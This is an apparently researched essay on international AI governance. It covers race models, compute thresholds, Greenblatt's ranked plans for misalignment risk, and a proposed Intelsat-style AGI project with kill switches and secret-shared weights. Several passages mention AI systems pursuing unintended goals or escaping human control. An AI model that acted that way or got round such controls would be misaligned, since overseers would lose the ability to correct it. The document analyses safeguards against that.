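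Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete policies to later work. One policy that would fit their approach is to grant licences to train the most capable systems only to developers that sign over a fixed share of their future profits to a fund for everyone alive. Governments would have to set this condition early, before any developer knows how much it would be giving up.

The argument supports "some share" of the gains but doesn't establish how large, so 1 per cent and 50 per cent both satisfy it. The method also doesn't determine who would run the fund or how to resolve the serious conflicts between the desiderata. Under the first heading, there should be an ability to impose drastic controls in an emergency, and Bostrom and colleagues mention worldwide surveillance or a single decision-making authority over the whole world. Under the second, policymakers should keep power from concentrating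 more than necessary. This is Dafoe's tension between security and autonomy again, and arrows from every starting point cannot resolve it, because how much concentration is necessary depends on how a person weighs tyranny against catastrophe.

The exercise also assumes that superintelligence may arrive in this century and transform the economy. Bostrom and colleagues say they do not argue for this assumption. A reader who rejects it can treat the paper as a thought experiment.

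A deeper limit is that the vector field covers people's values, whereas Gaus's landscape consists of institutions. We can know that everyone should care more about wide benefits and less turbulence without knowing whether a particular half-built institution would do harm. The negotiator learns which values to give more weight, but she still has to work out whether a weak inspectorate is better than none.

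### Aiming for a waystation

MacAskill himself proposes aiming for somewhere in between. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he rejects utopianism because nearly every utopia since Plato's has looked appalling to later generations. He also rejects what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which means solving the most urgent problem and then the next. He argues that many huge problems will come at once as superintelligence arrives, and that people will need some way to rank them. Someone who only deals with problems as they arise has no way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

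MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers should head for before they know where to go next. He adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want, to describe what a viatopia contains. For a society, he suggests that the goods useful for reaching almost any future include wealth, scientific knowledge, an ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He would add conditions that help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible, giving people the ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments tend to win.

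A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a stricter definition. A society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome lies at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge today. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society certain to reach 45 doesn't qualify. A society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching 90, and otherwise 0, does qualify because its expected value is 54.

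The test is surprisingly tolerant of risk. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of extinction, counted as zero, would score 50 and pass. MacAskill clearly does not want that, since his list includes very low catastrophic risk. For moral views that reject averaging outcomes this way, he offers another version, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. That version would be better for use in policy.

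MacAskill agrees with Simmons that people need something to aim at beyond the next improvement, and with Gaus that they cannot describe the best society from here. He therefore proposes aiming for viatopia, which is closer and less specific. But a society with abundant wealth, no wars and excellent public reasoning is still far from the present one, and nobody has lived in it, so Gaus's problem still applies, though less severely.

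The list also doesn't easily answer the question MacAskill put to the piecemeal engineers. Faster AI would bring wealth and knowledge sooner, and slower AI might lower catastrophic risk. Wealth, knowledge and lower catastrophic risk are all on the list, but he doesn't rank them, though he calls the list provisional and may yet do so. Two of his other conditions are also in tension. He wants to keep many futures possible, but he also wants the new arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A regime that nobody could overturn would already have ruled out some futures, though perhaps it would be right to do so.

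A reader of the newsletter objected to the word "we". The reader wrote that if humanity could productively discuss where it wanted to go, it would already have done so, and that expecting a consensus is itself utopian. This is a fair complaint about an essay that never says who would steer. Charbel Raphael, replying on an online forum, thought no single framework was enough. He would let small and medium-sized communities experiment with their own visions, keep a budget for the most pressing problems, and treat viatopia as a shared culture that gives people a common direction. He considered the shared culture the hard part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design. His counterexample was the United Nations Charter, which he credited with creating alignment without uniformity. The Charter, however, was agreed in 1945, at the end of a world war, and its strongest signatories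 kept a veto.

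## How does the best regime change with the constraints assumed?

The best regime depends on feasibility constraints, the limits that its designer takes as given. In 1945, for example, the great powers insisted on a veto in the Security Council. A designer who accepted this would have ended up with something like the existing council, while one who ignored it could have drawn up a fairer council that those powers would never have joined. Similarly, two people with the same values can recommend opposite regimes for AI because they disagree about whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

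### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith first define a state of affairs, roughly, as feasible if people could actually bring it about. They then propose two tests. A proposal fails the first if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. The second compares the proposals that pass. One is more feasible than another if the people who would carry it out are more likely to succeed, given soft constraints such as their institutions, economy and culture.

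A soft constraint lowers the chance of success but can change. President Trump's opposition to strict regulation is soft because a serious accident or a new president could remove it. A rule requiring inspectors to detect every small experiment on every ordinary computer in the world comes close to violating a hard constraint. Much of what matters for AI governance falls between soft and hard constraints. For example, nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify what a chip has computed without exposing its owner's secrets, but more research could settle that.

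Gilabert and Lawford-Smith apply the tests to basic principles, to the institutions that would implement them, and to the reforms that would lead to those institutions. They concentrate on the reforms, which other philosophers had discussed least. A regime's institutions can do well on the tests while the reforms needed to reach them do badly. For example, no law of physics prevents the United States and China from putting their largest data centres under joint control, but it is hard to name the first reform that would lead there.

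In its usual form, the comparative test measures how likely people are to succeed if they try. It ignores whatever keeps them from trying, which is a serious omission here. Suppose a treaty would have a 60 per cent chance of working if both governments seriously attempted it, but there is only a 5 per cent chance that they will. Its overall chance of working is then 3 per cent. Two people who agree on these figures may still disagree about whether the treaty is feasible, because one is relying on the 60 per cent figure and the other on the 3 per cent figure.

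### When one condition cannot be met

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the theorem of the second best in 1956. Let x₁, …, xₙ describe an arrangement, for example the number of inspectors and the height of a cap on training. F measures how good the arrangement is, and G describes what the available resources allow. The ideal is the solution to

maximise F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0.

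Write Fᵢ for the effect on F of a small increase in xᵢ, and Gᵢ for the effect on G. At the best point,

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

The left side is the rate at which it would be worth trading xᵢ for xₙ, and the right side is the rate at which resources permit the trade. Now suppose that something prevents the first of these conditions from holding, so that

F₁ / Fₙ = k · G₁ / Gₙ, where k is not 1.

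The best arrangement still available then satisfies

Fᵢ / Fₙ = [Gᵢ + m(Qᵢ − kRᵢ)] / [Gₙ + m(Qₙ − kRₙ)].

Here Qᵢ and Rᵢ are the effects of a small increase in xᵢ on the two ratios in the broken condition, F₁/Fₙ and G₁/Gₙ, and m measures how much the new constraint matters compared with the old one. If the terms containing m were zero, the original rule would still apply. They generally aren't zero, because changing xᵢ alters F directly and now also increases or reduces the damage from the broken condition. The other conditions were good rules only while the first one held, so continuing to meet them can give a worse result than departing from them.

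Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives the example of a small country that produces good X and imports goods Y and Z. With no other distortions, it should have no tariffs. But suppose it can't remove its tariff on Z. If people use Y together with Z, the country should subsidise Y, because the tariff makes people buy too little Z and the subsidy leads them to buy more. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on Y is between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the tariff on Z. Free trade in Y, which would be ideal without the tariff on Z, is not the best choice in any of these cases.

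If two parts of a system don't affect each other at all, a failure in one is no reason to change the other. Lipsey accepts this exception to the theorem but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases of it in real economies. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, adds that the theorem applies only when an obstacle breaks one of the conditions for the ideal outcome, though political theorists often write as if any obstacle were enough. If an inspection agency's only obstacle is the loss of half its budget, for example, it should still divide its money so that the last pound spent on each task does equal good.

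Wiens also extends the theorem from institutions to principles. If a society can't strike the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and security either. Dafoe's two master principles for AI, security and autonomy, may need a different balance in a world that has already failed to share AI's benefits fairly.

### A halt that only one country observes

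Many people who want the world to stop building more capable AI must decide what to recommend if only one country would stop. The following model is invented and much too simple, but it shows what the answer turns on. Let a and b be the restraint of countries A and B, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete halt, and let

loss = (1 − a)² + (1 − b)² + d(a − b)².

The first two terms are the danger from each country's own development. The third is the danger from an imbalance between them, for instance if one country halts and the other gains military dominance by continuing. The ideal is for both to halt, which makes the loss zero.

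If B refuses any restraint, b is 0 and A's best choice is a = 1/(1 + d). With d = 3, the loss is 2 if A does nothing, 4 if it halts completely, and 1.75 if it adopts a quarter of full restraint, which is its best choice. With d = 0.5, halting completely is better than doing nothing (a loss of 1.5 against 2), but two-thirds restraint is better still. A should halt completely regardless of what B does only if d is 0, meaning that the two countries' choices don't interact.

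The argument over a unilateral halt is therefore largely about d. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) compares restricting AI in one's own country, without a worldwide framework, to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring world peace. The comparison makes sense if AI mainly gives power to whoever builds it. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape human control no matter who builds it will put d close to zero, since no country would gain anything lasting from being first.

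The model also treats B's refusal as fixed, although it is a soft constraint. If B matched half of whatever A did, a complete halt by A would produce a loss of 1, half the loss from doing nothing, even with d = 3. Advocates of a unilateral halt often hope B would respond this way, but they need some evidence that it would.

Lipsey concluded from his own theorem that policymakers should make piecemeal improvements in specific situations, based on evidence and a good deal of judgement. He thought nobody could calculate the second-best arrangement for a whole economy, because it has too many distortions and nobody has modelled them together. He also argued that when technology is changing in response to uncertain research, people can't even define the best allocation until the results are in. AI governance fits this description well.

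### What inspectors can see

If monitoring were perfect, governments could forbid exactly the AI development they considered dangerous and permit the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider imperfect monitoring and find four arrangements that might be viable for AI with military uses. One is hegemony, in which a single country or company gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms without anyone else's agreement. The other three are multilateral.

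Non-proliferation with norms of use, or "NPT+", is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A small club of powers keeps the technology, denies it to everyone else and agrees on norms for using it. In return, the excluded countries get some of the benefits, perhaps by using advanced AI over the internet without holding a copy. This arrangement needs the least monitoring, because it is easier to track goods that cross borders than to watch what a great power does at home. It also preserves the leading states' advantage, so they have less reason to refuse.

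But non-proliferation makes the world safe only if the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, more warheads gave them little extra advantage, so they could agree to cut their numbers. AI may develop similarly if developers learn to build safe systems that are nearly as capable as unsafe ones. But if each advance keeps bringing a large advantage, the members of the club will keep taking risks to beat one another. The bargain with the excluded countries could also fail if ordinary industries come to need the same chips as the most advanced AI. Weak restrictions may even increase the danger, since a state with fewer chips and serious enemies has more reason to skimp on safety to keep up.

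The second option is verified limits on development. In the milder version states enforce a cap on themselves while a third party checks. In the stronger one an international body gains some control over development, so that nobody can carry out a large training run without its permission. Either way, the parties need

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If inspectors need three months to notice a secret project and governments need four more to stop it, breakout must take longer than seven months. Violations can be detected faster under a ban on all training runs above a certain size than under a rule that permits some large runs depending on their purpose. States will also ask whether the regime's collapse would leave them worse off than before. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits on large runs to be easiest to agree before any country has pulled far ahead. Trump's belief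 that the United States is already ahead makes this condition harder to meet.

They find no clear case of great powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is not a clear case, because its leading members had nuclear weapons instead, it contained no serious inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. The argument depends heavily on the qualification about substitutes, since their own list of treaties since 1868 includes the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, under which the two superpowers accepted inspections. But the superpowers could spare those missiles, and nobody knows of a substitute for advanced AI.

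A cap could also make a race worse. If large computing projects favour whoever is biggest, then without a cap the leader might eventually get too far ahead to challenge, and everyone could stop cutting corners. A cap would hold the leader back while others caught up, leaving several competitors just short of a decisive advance and each tempted to cheat.

The third option, an international monopoly, gives one body control of the essential inputs, probably through the supply of advanced chips. Any large training run outside the monopoly would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a particular state's run was permitted. A monopoly with a big enough lead might need even less policing, since rivals would see no chance of catching up. But governments would have to hand over a technology that might decide their security, and trust that no member would capture the institution.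 If fairly modest systems could help terrorists build biological weapons, a lead at the frontier would not prevent this, and the monopoly would still need worldwide monitoring.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible of the three regimes, but they don't call it the best. They don't know whether the danger will level off, how good verification technology can become, how much scrutiny great powers will tolerate, or how strongly AI favours the largest developer. They place AI at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when regulators don't yet understand the risks, but if they wait, the technology will be in the hands of people who resist regulation. They suggest starting with a few measures that would help under all three regimes.

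Sharing technology might make a bargain possible even when monitoring is weak. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a paper on technology races, examines deals in which the leader shares part of its technology with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kinds. Such a deal can sometimes hold where paying the laggard to stay out would fail. Whether it holds depends on how far ahead the leader is, and under some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

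### How hard the rivals race

How much enforcement a regime needs depends on what developers gain by breaking its rules. Sometimes they mainly need to agree on a standard, as two countries do when they choose a common format for safety reports. Emery-Xu and colleagues think professional norms and informal international rules can then provide most of the coordination needed. If each developer gains by dropping a precaution that the others keep, the regime needs rewards and penalties to maintain the standard.

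Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this second situation in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

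The teams also differ from a single careful developer in how they feel about losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team therefore does not care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all of them choose the same safety level s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost,

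se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive longer formulas for two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where everyone knows everyone's. For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
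|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous here. More surprisingly, information can too, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks that it lacked while it could still hope to be strong. When all capabilities are public, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the runner-up. It can take full precautions if its lead is at least e, but with a smaller lead it cuts them in proportion, so a close race is very dangerous.

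These patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. When µ and e are both low, public information can be safer than private. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private.

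*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revisits the result with a model in which the leading team does not always win. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Otherwise, public information helps on balance, because rivals often discover that they are far apart and compete less hard. The model also lets the eventual loser affect safety. The race gets worse as the loser contributes a larger share of the danger, because each developer bears less of the blame for the outcome.

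Armstrong and colleagues left out several other features of real races. Their teams are all equally hostile to one another, know exactly how risky a shortcut is, and go straight to equilibrium without reacting to one another over time. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states with unequal knowledge, which is closer to the American and Chinese case. The results above all assume that teams cannot sign an agreement and check that it is kept. *Information in risky technology races*, which draws policy lessons from this kind of work, cautions against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

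The table still helps compare regimes. In this example, merging five hostile teams into two reduces the danger more than halving their enmity does, which favours a single project or at least fewer developers. But if skill counted for much more than shortcuts, ordinary competition would already be fairly safe, and there would be little reason to accept the risks of concentrated power. The model also suggests a possible drawback of a compute regime. Inspections would reveal how many chips each side has, which is useful if the sides can then jointly limit them, but if the agreement collapsed, the two governments would resume racing with a much better idea of how close they were.

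### The shrinking training run

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. This algorithmic progress erodes any fixed training threshold. If the necessary FLOP fall by a factor r each year, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today will need only 10²² after

ln 100 / ln r years.

The computing needed for a training run would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, 2.6 years if it improved sixfold, 1.7 years if sixteenfold and 1.1 years if sixtyfold. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, the original run would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days, and the later run would occupy ten chips for the same time. Satellite images might help to find 1,000 chips, but probably not ten, which would fit in a cupboard.

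These four rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on computer vision in which the computing power needed to train a model halved every six months. At that rate, it falls fourfold each year, and the hundredfold fall takes 3.3 years. Progress in language models could well be faster or slower.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can also measure different things. One might compare how much computing power two training methods need to predict the same text equally well. Another might compare the cheapest models that reached a given test score last year and this year. The second comparison can produce a much higher rate because it includes gains from better data, extra training after the main run, and copying the answers of stronger models. It is also more relevant to a cheater with few chips. But if a treaty halted development at the frontier,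 there would be no new stronger models to copy, and this rate would probably fall. A fast rate measured under open competition may therefore exaggerate how quickly a worldwide halt would erode.

The effect on a regime depends on what its threshold is for. A cap meant to hold back the frontier becomes looser each year, because a training run of the same size produces a more capable system. At a threefold annual gain, a developer that never exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP could after 4.2 years train a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A regime that has to keep a dangerous capability away from everybody needs to divide its threshold by r every year and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Proposals for worldwide limits therefore include falling thresholds or even restrictions on research. At the threefold rate, governments would have about four years to develop defences or better safety methods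 before ten chips were enough to produce the capability. At the sixtyfold rate, they would have about 13 months, which is hardly enough time to negotiate a treaty.

An international monopoly has the same problem, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that the most advanced models kept needing more computing power even as older results became cheaper to reproduce. If that continues, a monopoly that only has to stay ahead could survive for years, but not if older models could cause a catastrophe in anyone's hands.

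### How much governments will do

The constraints so far concern what people can see and build. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) instead ranks strategies by the political will they require. The strategies address misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. For each level of will, Greenblatt asks how much lead time there would be, meaning time someone could spend on safety before competition forced them to move on.

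- Plan A requires strong international cooperation. It would allow about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability.
- Plan B requires the American government to secure one to three years of lead time for a concentrated safety effort.
- Plan C relies on the leading AI company, which would spend its lead of two to nine months on misalignment and then quickly hand further work over to AI systems, perhaps with rather improvised safeguards.
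- Plan D assumes hardly any support from the institution. A small team inside a company would use a limited share of its computing power to get useful safety research out of AI systems and prepare a handover that might be safe.

Greenblatt adds a Plan E for a world with almost no dedicated effort, where the main task is to create more political will. The ranking avoids the common mistake of designing for Plan A and then having no alternative when governments refuse. A safety team that expects to have six months needs research it can finish in that time and can't use a treaty organisation designed for a ten-year slowdown.

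By this measure, the American government in late 2026 falls short of Plan B. Its chip controls help provide the lead that Plan B requires, but it has not decided to use that lead for safety. OpenAI's voluntary pauses in training are closer to Plan C.

A later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, shows how much can depend on the political will it assumes. In it, a wise American president proposes a joint regulatory regime, and China agrees. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat" but requires its rivals to behave believably. The scenario's creators thought China would plausibly agree because it shares many of America's worries about rapid change and loss of control.

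Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political transformation it depends on. He thinks the AI 2040 scenario confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side would have an incentive to honour. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who gets access to the best research. He notes that the agreement has a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years by the scenario's own estimate.

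Friedman is right if the scenario is meant to show that cooperation is likely. But assuming the will to cooperate is reasonable for the narrower purpose of working out what governments should do if it appears, perhaps suddenly after an accident. An adviser preparing for that possibility needs to know whether the inspections would work, while one deciding where to focus effort this year also needs to know how likely the will is to appear.

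### The assumption each regime depends on

Most regimes rest on more than one assumption, but for each regime we can name the assumptions that would do the most damage if they were false.

| Regime | Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Halt by one country | An imbalance between countries matters little, or others will follow | The country that carries on gains power, and the total danger may rise |
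| Network of overlapping bodies | Developers mainly need to agree on common standards | Members drop the standards whenever doing so gives them an advantage |
| Regulated private competition | The dangerous race is between firms that regulators can reach | Governments race in secret, and careful countries fall behind |
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | The danger levels off, and excluded states can share the benefits without the chips | The club goes on racing, and excluded states try to break in |
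| Compute regime | States can stop a cheater before breakout, and training does not become cheap too quickly | A cheater builds the forbidden system, or small groups of chips escape inspection |
| Single project | One body can control the inputs or stay far ahead, and no faction can capture it | Secret rivals survive, or the captor holds power that nobody can check |
| Government-secured lead for safety work (Plan B) | The leading country has a real lead and chooses to spend it on safety | Rivals catch up before the work is done, or the lead goes into further capability |

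## How could a single international project be set up?

A single project can work only if no faction can capture it and it either controls the inputs to advanced AI or stays far ahead of everyone else. Few proposals explain how to create such a body. William MacAskill tried to in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a plain-English draft of the founding treaty. He called the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He was sure that many of his details were wrong, but he wanted to give people something definite to criticise and to have a design ready in case some event suddenly changed the political mood.

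Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan for an international project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and then superintelligence. Its central idea is that an international project brings most of its benefits even if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions. The United States would decide the rest, which should make the plan easier for the US government to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

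### The founding deal

First, advocates in the United States persuade their government to open talks. A small group of other democracies forms a coalition in advance to bargain together. The coalition then strikes a deal with the United States, and the founders invite everyone else only after that.

MacAskill proposes nine founding countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have companies that are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out as a founder to make it easier for China to join. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members. He admits that the founding group is unrepresentative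 and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control.

The founders invest in proportion to their equity, which the plan divides as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", half of it split equally between countries and half by population;
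- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval for their own runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research.

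Such large runs would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks a decisive lead would let the project slow down or stop at the most dangerous points. But if the project never got its monopoly, it would only have sped up the race. The project would also be very expensive. He estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. For one such run, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders $150 billion between them.

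### Counting the votes

Votes follow equity, except that companies and individuals get none. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include the choice of company, the limits on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which countries are in good standing, and amendments to the treaty. Starting or pausing a particular training run is not on the list, although the safety policy for such runs would need two-thirds of the votes.

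If countries buy the whole 23 per cent, the nine founders have 67 per cent of the votes, just above the 66.7 per cent they need. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of just under 1.9 per cent each and one of them refuses, the total falls to 65.1 per cent, and the United States has to find support outside the founding group.

This constraint weakens as companies buy more of the shares, because their equity drops out of the count.

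| Who buys the 23% | Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | What the US needs to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 more points of voting equity |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 more points |
| Companies only | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Companies only, and the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

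The last row is a real possibility, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

The United States would also start with 67.5 per cent of the equity that has an owner, whoever eventually bought the rest. The project sells the other 23 per cent in stages, so only 77 per cent has an owner before the first sale. Unless the treaty counted unsold shares, the United States could reach two-thirds alone until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. Some of the most important choices, such as which company to hire, would probably be made in that period.

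In these cases only the rule about founders restrains the United States. Six of the nine founders have to agree, so the United States needs five others. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would provide four, and any one of the chip countries could provide the fifth. The four chip countries could block a major decision together. But MacAskill includes this rule in his description of the plan and not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that draft, the United States could amend the treaty by itself if it held 67.5 per cent of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight and easy to fix, but much of the allies' protection depends on this rule.

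MacAskill favors fixed, weighted votes because they avoid problems with two alternatives. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if votes were based on population, a country might multiply its citizens very quickly after AGI, for instance by creating digital ones, and vote itself into power. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. However, fixed weights could end up badly out of proportion to the populations they represent.

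### Guarding against the largest member

To keep the United States from ignoring votes once AGI exists, MacAskill wants the project to place half its data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and to give every founding country's leaders access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds agreed.

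He suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. To split a secret number S among nine founders so that any six can recover it, the project picks random numbers a₁ to a₅ and forms

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Founder 1 gets the value f(1), founder 2 gets f(2), and so on. Six values are enough to work out the whole curve, and therefore S = f(0). Five values reveal nothing about S if the arithmetic is done in a suitable finite number system. In practice, S would be the key that decrypts the weights.

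A data centre has to unlock the weights to run the model, and whoever controls it might then copy them. Some chips have protected areas meant to prevent this, but Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a full-size model would not fit into the protected areas of the chips then available.

A host government might also disconnect a kill switch. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a design that would guard against this. Each participating country regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the data centres run only while enough messages arrive, so cutting the line would shut them down. With nine founding countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six founders would have to withhold their messages to halt the project. American engineers with enough time might still remove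 the mechanism.

In the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill conceded in a footnote about the kill switches that the US plausibly "wouldn't stand for this." He also relayed a milder version from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would be easier to accept, but if the United States seized the project, it could carry on with whatever chips remained.

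### What outsiders get

A country that stays out of the project is in good standing if it verifiably refrains from unapproved training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and does not attack members, including by hacking. It receives part of the 10 per cent of equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models over the internet, and the right to trade in products made with AI. Members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

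These terms are meant to make theft, sabotage and secret racing less attractive. How well they would work depends on the project's profits. If the project made $1 trillion a year, the 10 per cent would be worth $100 billion, or about $12 for each of eight billion people. A poor country might value that less than access to the models. China would get a minority stake in a project that its main rival controlled, and would have to rely on that rival's promise not to use the results against it, which would be hardest to enforce after the project had succeeded.

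The treaty would be an interim agreement. The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the project reaching AGI, as judged by an expert committee, or by 2045, whichever came sooner. MacAskill thinks people will design a better permanent system once they have thought longer and have AGI to help them. He took the idea of an interim treaty from Intelsat.

### How Intelsat did it

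In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T told regulators that it wanted to build an international satellite network. The government disliked the idea because AT&T planned to serve mainly rich countries, which provided most of the telephone traffic, while the government wanted to reach developing countries before communism spread there. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, and he announced both in May.

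Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 and told it to work with other countries on a satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the US government had committed to a multilateral project before it consulted any partners or knew how one would work. It then kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because they would probably have demanded one vote per country. The European countries considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

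The interim agreements of August 1964 based votes on expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because calls to places like Hawaii qualified. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent.

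Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

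The allies accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, and the Europeans correctly expected to bargain from a stronger position later. Talks on definitive agreements began in 1969, the year Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent, and the new agreements came into force in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the United States used the system, took management away from COMSAT after a transition, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. The first arrangement had taken two years to negotiate, from 1962 to 1964, and lasted about eight and a half years. Its replacement took a little over two years to negotiate and almost two more to come into force.

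Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. A Soviet-led rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Where satellites differ from AGI

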